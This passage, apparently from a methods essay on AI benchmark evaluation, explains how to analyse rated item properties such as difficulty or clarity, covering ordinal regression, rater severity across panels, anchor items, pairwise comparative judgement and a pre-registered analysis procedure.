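Q's tasks are clearer on average, but its average rating is almost three times as high. Its clearest tasks cannot score below 0, so they don't offset the unclear ones. More raters would not help, and Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve the problem. Whether the reversal matters depends on the purpose. A benchmark builder who wants to avoid vague tasks is right to prefer P, because over a tenth of Q's tasks are rated 2 or 3. The share of tasks at each rating shows this better than either average.

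Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered models, which estimate where the boundaries between levels lie instead of assuming equal steps. In the most common type, the cumulative model,

P(rating is k or higher) = F(t − τ_k)

Here t is the item's position on an underlying scale, τ_k is the boundary below level k, and F is a logistic or normal curve. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) explains how to fit this type of model and two others with free software. Adjacent-category models, such as the Rasch model used for hateful comments, compare each level with its neighbour. Sequential models treat a rating as a series of steps, and an item can reach each step only after passing the one before.

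Some researchers already use ordered models for graded answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes one that pools information across items, which helps when each item has few scores.

When researchers use ratings to predict a model's success, a simpler option is to estimate a separate pass rate for each level. This requires no assumption about the steps between levels, but it needs enough items at every level.

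Stanford AIMS Lab considers treating the levels as numbers usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced levels. But many benchmark scales have only three or four, and raters effectively used only two levels on some of the five-level questions about hateful comments. Liddell and Kruschke warn that an analysis that treats levels as numbers offers no sure way to detect the errors this can cause, so the practical check is to fit an ordered model too and compare the results.

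### Benchmarks rated by different panels

Comparing two benchmarks is riskier than comparing two groups of items within one. Suppose a model passes 70% of the items in benchmark X and 55% of those in benchmark Y. One panel gave X's items an average difficulty of 2.8, and another gave Y's items 3.4. The second panel may give higher ratings than the first would to the same items, so these averages don't establish that the model did worse on Y because its items are harder.

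If the panels share no raters or items, the data cannot separate these explanations. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a guide to software for many-facet Rasch models, recommends making an explicit assumption in such cases. One could assume that the two sets of items are equally difficult on average, or that the two panels are equally strict. The second assumption is reasonable if the researchers assigned raters to the panels at random. The guide suggests trying more than one assumption to see how much the results change.

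The missing link affects only comparisons between the benchmarks. Estimated differences between items within X or within Y remain valid, as do conclusions about which model's performance falls faster within either benchmark.

Anchor items, which both panels rate, help separate a difference between the panels from a difference between the benchmarks. Suppose the panels share 20 anchors, and the first panel's ratings of them average 2.5 while the second's average 2.9. The second panel then rates about 0.4 higher, which leaves only 0.2 of the original 0.6 as a difference between the benchmarks. If the difference between the panels varies from anchor to anchor with a standard deviation of 0.6, the 0.4 estimate has a standard error of 0.13 (0.6 / √20), so the remaining 0.2 could easily be zero.

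In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) tested how few shared recordings, or anchors, are needed to place all raters on one scale. In a scoring session for the Test of Spoken English, every rater scored six shared recordings as well as those assigned to them, and even smaller sets of the shared recordings were enough. Recordings with high scores gave the most stable links between raters, and those with low scores gave the least stable. Recordings of uneven performances, which were harder to rate, tended to work better than consistent ones. The clearest examples therefore may not make the best anchors for benchmarks, although high-scoring items may not have the same advantage on other scales.

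A stronger design has raters from each panel score items from both benchmarks. The simplest way to do this is to mix all the items and assign them to raters at random, without showing which benchmark they come from. A strict rater then lowers both averages about equally.

Not every rater has to rate every item. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes an overlapping plan that connects all judges with 83% fewer ratings than a complete plan, but its results are less precise. If most items can have only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters score the same linking set. But results were more precise when two raters scored every case.

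Even perfectly linked ratings would not explain the model's lower score on Y, since the benchmarks may differ in many other ways. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* reports a similar comparison, in which models averaged 62% on a sample of English questions and 48% on a sample in Indian languages. It rightly presents these figures as descriptive, because the two sources may also differ in subjects, difficulty and translation. Isolating the effect of language would require testing models on the same questions in matched translations.

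### Comparing items directly

Raters can also avoid the problem of severity by comparing two items at a time, as experts did with the GCSE questions. Someone who compares an item from X with one from Y has no opportunity to be strict with both. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(item i is judged harder than item j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d_i − d_j)))

Here d is an item's perceived difficulty. According to *Comparative judgement in education research*, the method assumes that people are consistent when they make relative judgements and inconsistent when they make absolute ones. Several studies support this, though most of them concern answers or use language models as raters:

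| What was judged | Measure | Separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' short answers, by crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Advice, by two language models | Correlation between the two | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Difficulty of reading questions, by ChatGPT-3.5 | Correlation with real difficulty | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Difficulty of primary school maths, by three language models | Correlation with real difficulty | 0.49 | 0.73 |

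The first two rows come from *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) and *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026). The third is an earlier result that *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites. The last comes from *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026).

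Comparing the two methods fairly is difficult. In the study of maths questions, each set of 60 items received 60 separate ratings but 1,770 comparisons, so the comparison method had far more data. The separate ratings were also coarse, with only one decimal place. When Kolesnikova and colleagues gave the models two examples of known difficulty and used the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer, the correlation for separate ratings rose to 0.67, close to the 0.72 for comparisons under the same conditions.

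*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted people's separate ratings of image captions into pairwise judgments to compare agreement more fairly. People still agreed more when they compared captions directly. But this advantage doesn't hold for every property, since separate scores were more reliable for judging quality in the study of advice.

The evidence is less clear for human judgements of difficulty. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), whose SAT study found a correlation of 0.79, argue in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* that comparisons are more accurate. But Kolesnikova and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because they found no study that ran both procedures independently and judged them by the same measure. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, also note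 that little research supports the method, given how widely exam boards have begun to use it.

Comparisons can be reliable without being accurate, and the judges' comparisons of the GCSE questions predicted real difficulty poorly. Benton also warns against treating the resulting scale as a measure of difficulty for students. The distance between two questions on the scale reflects how readily judges call one harder than the other, not how much less often students answer the harder one correctly.

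Comparisons also can't show whether both items in a pair are too vague to use. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, therefore combine comparisons with ordinary ratings in one statistical model that also corrects for severity and other biases. They applied it to MT-Bench, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.80, so about one pair of chatbots in ten changed order. The same approach could work for test items, using comparisons to order them and ratings to place them on an absolute scale.

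### An analysis procedure

Researchers who want to use a rated property to explain a difference between models should choose one main analysis, including the cut-off, the rule for combining ratings and the measure of the fall, before they see the models' results. Otherwise they could pick the version with the most striking outcome.

The next step is to publish each rater's scores and repeat the analysis with each rater's labels alone. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, do part of this for conversations rather than test items. Three people and two language models scored 242 customer service conversations. In the telecom conversations, all three people gave much higher scores for safety than the models did. People gave lower scores than the models for reaching the customer's goal despite speech recognition errors, but the size of the gap depended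 on the person. In one test condition, the three people's averages were 0.06, 0.13 and 0.27.

Separate scores also let readers spot problems. Singh and colleagues point out that one person's average scores for the retail conversations were identical in all three conditions, which makes agreement look better than it is. However, their main comparison with the models uses only one person's scores, and they measure agreement on averages, not on individual conversations.

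Researchers should then carry the uncertainty in the ratings into the comparison of models. One way is to fit two equations together. An ordered model estimates each item's position t from its ratings, allowing for severity, while a second equation relates that position to success:

log-odds that model m passes item i = a_m − b_m × t_i

The difference between b_A and b_B shows which model's log-odds fall faster. Because the positions are estimates, their uncertainty widens the interval around this difference. Changing some labels at random and repeating the analysis many times is a poor way to account for that uncertainty, because it adds new errors to the old ones. In the example of the mislabelled items, changing another 20% of the labels would shrink A's gap from 24 points to about 14.

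Fitting the equations together can make the analysis circular when each item has only two or three ratings, because the models' results can then shift the estimated positions towards whatever makes these models fail. Estimating the positions from the ratings alone would show how much this matters. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* avoids a similar problem by leaving out the model under study when it groups questions by how many models answered them correctly.

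A simpler check is to leave out the items with the least certain ratings. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) gives a standard error for every item's difficulty and repeats its analysis without the least certain 10% or 20%. Its difficulty values were very precise, with an average of 1,879 responses per item. The programs that predicted these values had larger errors after the exclusion. With three raters per item, excluding the least certain items could change the results much more. It would also remove many borderline items, so the results would apply mainly to clear cases.

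A single adjustment for another property, such as length or stakes, may not be enough when comparing models. In the example of raters who mistake length for difficulty, length affects B and not A, so the analysis has to let the effect of length differ between models. Comparing short items only with short ones and long items only with long ones does this. Both models then drop by about 14 points from easy to hard, and the false difference between their gaps disappears.

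Individual items can also favour one kind of model. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of mathematics questions with formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that some models may handle better because of their training data. Educational testers call this differential item functioning and look for it by comparing how test-takers of equal overall ability do on each item. If a few such items happen to be labelled "hard", the gap between two models on hard items can differ from their gap on other items for reasons that have little to do with difficulty.

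Finally, researchers should try other cut-offs and other rules for combining ratings. A four-level scale has three possible cut-offs, and with three raters, an item can count as hard if at least one, at least two or all three place it above the cut-off. That gives nine ways to split the items. Some of the groups will be too small to be useful. On SWE-bench, for example, all three developers rejected only 61 of 1,699 descriptions. If A's score falls faster than B's when one rater's vote is enough but not when a majority is required, the finding depends on items the raters disagreed on, and researchers can read those items to see what they have in common.
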